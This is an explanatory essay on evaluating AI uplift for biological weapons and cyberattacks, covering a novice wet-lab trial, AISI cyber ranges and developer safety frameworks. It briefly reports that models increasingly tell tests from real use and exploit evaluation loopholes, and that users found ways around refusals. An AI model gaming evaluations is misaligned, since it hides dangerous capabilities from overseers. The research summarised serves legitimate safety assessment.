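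In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge helps beginners in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests turned off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

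The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells.

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

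So few people finished that the main result is very uncertain. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

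The rest of the data suggest that the models helped a little. People who had them got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large average effect is therefore unlikely, but the models may have had no effect.

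Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on written and computer-based tasks. They gave 57 novices biology problems from eight tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who used models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. As in several of the medical experiments, the models often did better alone than with a person using them.

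The two studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference between a fourfold gain and a gain of perhaps 1.4 times has more to do with the tasks than with the models. A novice can do well on a multiple-choice test by copying the model's answer, but in a laboratory they still have to use that answer to grow living cells.

### What held the novices back

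A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and find hard to put into words. Some of the trial's results fit this explanation. For example, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks, found that bad advice was also to blame. Before the hands-on part of the DNA task, participants had to work out which materials to combine and how, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people went into their last attempt with a plan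 that could have worked, and 12 participants succeeded.

| | People with a workable plan | Succeeded | Success rate at the hands-on step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original count | 56 | 12 | 21% |
| Recount | 29 | 12 | 41% |

The 29 were probably more careful than the rest, so the others might not have done as well even with a workable plan. Still, the recount attributes to planning much of the failure previously attributed to hands-on work, and models can improve quickly at planning. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and that they handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift, which is plausible, but nobody can tell from transcripts alone how much more.

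*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that inexperience gives little protection, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the novices without a model grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks, and the organisers had supplied the laboratory and the materials.

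The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported larger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they had a model as when they had only the internet. AISI also said that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first result is about writing a plan, so it fits with Zhang and colleagues' fourfold gain. The second is hard to interpret without knowing how many novices would have succeeded without a model, since five novices in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks without one.

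### Newer trials of written plans

Researchers can run trials of written plans faster and more safely than laboratory trials. In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights published one of the broadest so far in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team recruited people with little or no relevant training and asked them to plan an imagined attack. Some planned with a model from the start, some with only a search engine, and some first without a model and then with one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

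Graders sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material gain over ordinary internet research in only one of the four areas, radiological weapons. A test that scored only the quality of the instructions would have indicated a danger in areas where the model made no confirmed difference to what people could plan. One reason may be that a search engine already provides much of the same information. Similarly, a chatbot's good medical advice may add little for someone who can read the NHS website.

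An inconclusive result can also be mistaken for evidence that a model gives no dangerous help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices used either its model Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. The trial included no laboratory work, its result was not statistically significant, and one participant's score was far from the others. Reflection concludes that neither model materially helps novices. A small, inconclusive comparison between two models can't establish this, because both might help novices more than the internet alone. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

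### A test with no human in between

In all these trials, a person has to ask the model for help, judge its reply and act on it. When members of the public consulted chatbots about their symptoms, many correct answers were lost at these steps. A model that acts through software doesn't need a person to relay its answers, so they aren't lost this way. The clearest example comes from computer security.

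AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the models try to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI reports that it completed 22 steps on average.

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both of these OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

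| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models used existing attack tools, but they also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own.

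This interactive test is much closer to the real task than a set of questions about computer security. The model has to find out how the network is built, choose an approach, and recover when something fails. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence of danger than a high score on a knowledge test.

Some conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had turned off the safeguards that limit the models' use for hacking, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In a real company, a noisy attempt might set off an alarm and lead staff to shut the intruder out. AISI has acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for triggering alerts.

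Results on real software are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% in each of the first three categories. The newer model is clearly much more capable, but its perfect record on Zero Energy does not mean that it can break into any system.

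People still have to do the physical work in biology, though software is taking over parts of it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three kinds of computer-based biology task, including writing instructions for laboratory robots. Every agent tested outperformed the median expert on all three. In three laboratory checks, a robot following a model's instructions assembled DNA correctly. As robots do more laboratory work, results from novices working by hand will become a less reliable guide to what a model makes possible.

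### Average benefit and rare misuse

A health service can judge a tool largely by its average effect. Penda Health would have good reason to use AI Consult if it made care slightly better in most visits, even if it never made an ordinary clinician outstanding. The risk of misuse may instead depend on a few highly capable people.

Suppose no novice could complete a dangerous project unaided, but a model enables 1 in 100 to do it. The average gain is one percentage point. If 77 people used the model in a trial, as in the Active Site study, there would be a 46% chance (0.99⁷⁷) that none of them succeeded. Even if one did, the difference from the group without the model would not be statistically significant. A hospital would be right to ignore a tool that helped one clinician in 100, but if 10,000 people wanted to carry out the dangerous project, the model would enable 100 of them to do it.

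These figures are invented, and the last step may exaggerate the danger. Very few people want to cause mass harm, and those who do may lack the patience for months of laboratory work. Skilled people might also need the model less. But they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so they might gain more from it than novices. The Active Site trial studied only novices, so it cannot settle this. One of the trial's researchers calls for studies of expert teams in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, but warns that these studies will be much harder to run.

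Repeated attempts also matter more for misuse. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) shows how much repeated attempts can raise a model's success rate. It tests whether models can plan complete procedures for copying DNA, a routine part of biological research. GPT-6 Astra passed 27% of the tasks on a single try and 72% (36 of 50) within ten tries. If its attempts had been independent, it would have passed about 96% within ten tries (1 − 0.73¹⁰), but it kept failing on some tasks.

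A patient with a headache usually acts on the first answer, so the equivalent of the 27% figure would be the relevant one for her. Someone who can try ten plans may get closer to the 72%, but only if they can recognise the right one. An expert might do so at a glance, while a novice might have to spend weeks testing each plan in the laboratory. In computer security, an attacker usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked. Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts would be a poor record for a medical device, but could be enough for an attacker if the failures go unnoticed.

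An inconclusive trial also means different things in the two settings. It was sensible not to claim a benefit when the Kenyan trial failed to establish one, but it would be a mistake to claim safety because a trial failed to establish a danger.

### When a low score misleads

A low score is reassuring only if the test let the model perform as well as it could. Some of the medical tests did not, for example because they required a single-letter answer or limited the number of steps the model could take.

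Fixed tests can understate dangerous capabilities as well. AISI plots progress on The Last Ones against the amount of text a model processes, up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), because a single score at a small token budget could understate what the model can do with a larger one. Refusals can also lower scores. In one of their tests, Zhang and colleagues gave a model zero whenever it declined to answer. That is reasonable for measuring what a user gets, but someone who found a way around the refusal would have access to a more capable model than the score implies. In the same study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

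Trials with people can underestimate models too. In the Active Site study, 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose the problem. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so it is uncertain whether more practice would have changed the result. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their trial as a worst-case estimate, partly because better tools and more experienced users may come later.

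Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. It warns that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release. Tests for these capabilities could understate what a model can do, whereas the main worry for medical AI is that tests overstate it.

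### Test scores in safety frameworks

Many developers have published safety frameworks, in which they set out what they will do if a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Gupta and colleagues find that these frameworks are mostly about whether a model would give non-experts expert-level instruction, whether it would materially improve their abilities, and whether they could reliably make and use a weapon as a result. A written test measures at most the quality of the instruction.

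Developers use such tests anyway because a model that lacks the necessary knowledge probably can't teach it. A low score on a good test is therefore a reason to rule out danger, and a high score is a reason to look further. An invented example shows why this worked better in the past. Suppose that one model in five would substantially help a novice, and that all such models outscore experts on a written test. A high score is then stronger evidence of danger when fewer harmless models also outscore experts.

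| Harmless models that outscore experts | Chance that a model with a high score is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

In the last row, every model passes, so a pass leaves the chance at 20%, where it started. Biology tests have come much closer to that situation. In 2024, AISI first tested a model that outscored biology PhD holders on AISI's own questions, and later models outscored them by a wide margin. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, on which people averaged 40%. All the models it lists scored higher, including two that OpenAI released for anyone to download, so a score above the human average evidently does not prevent a release by itself.

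METR's post describes the same change. Companies could once point to biology tests on which models did worse than experts, but models now outperform experts on most of them, so companies can no longer use these tests to rule out risk. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies were responding to this uncertainty rather than to evidence that the models would provide such help.

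OpenAI has applied the same rule to computer security. Its framework's highest level, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Before it had finished assessing its Astra model, OpenAI said that early results were too strong to rule out this level, and it expanded its testing of safeguards. AISI's results on Zero Energy later supported the rating. Here the test closely resembled the danger that the framework describes, which is much less true of a set of virology questions.

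### Acting before field evidence exists

The strongest reason for acting on test scores is that field evidence arrives late. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than LAB-Bench, a well-known written biology test, so time is a bigger obstacle than money. A developer that waited for a laboratory trial of each model would usually get the results after the model had been replaced.

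Safeguards also take months to build. If a developer begins only when a trial finds a serious risk, people will be using the model without protection in the meantime. The METR post argues that developers should have safeguards ready before there is evidence that they are needed. It proposes running trials about twice a year to check what the written test results mean, and using the written tests to screen each new model in between. This works only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards later, which it can't do for copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

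A small risk of a very large loss can also justify considerable spending on safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which models made novices five times as likely to complete the core tasks. An increase of 0.4 percentage points in the risk of a $1 trillion loss adds $4 billion to the expected loss. Safeguards would prevent only part of this, and the estimates are guesses about a very rare event, which varied widely between respondents.

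The same survey also provides a good argument for the other side. The median respondent expected 27% of the novices with models to complete the core tasks, and only 5% did. Virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%. If experts overestimate so badly how much a capable model will help a beginner, policies based on their reading of test scores may address a much smaller danger than the experts think. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it.

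False alarms also do harm. Filters that block dangerous questions about viruses also block some legitimate ones from students, vaccine researchers and doctors. Bengio and colleagues describe the choice of when to act as an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. If a developer raises an alarm over every new high score, fewer people may listen when the danger is real.

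How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how it will be used. A high score on a knowledge test is enough to justify a more realistic test, or a filter that the developer can loosen later. It is weak support for telling the public that a model can turn novices into weapon makers, because the one large laboratory trial found no such effect. The same score should count for more if people will be able to download and modify the model, since a mistake would be permanent. Zero Energy justifies a stronger response than any set of questions, because the models carried out the attack.

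Better evidence of how well test scores reflect real ability would make these decisions easier. University of Virginia researchers received a grant in October 2026 to study how closely AI test scores track what people can do in a biology laboratory, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.
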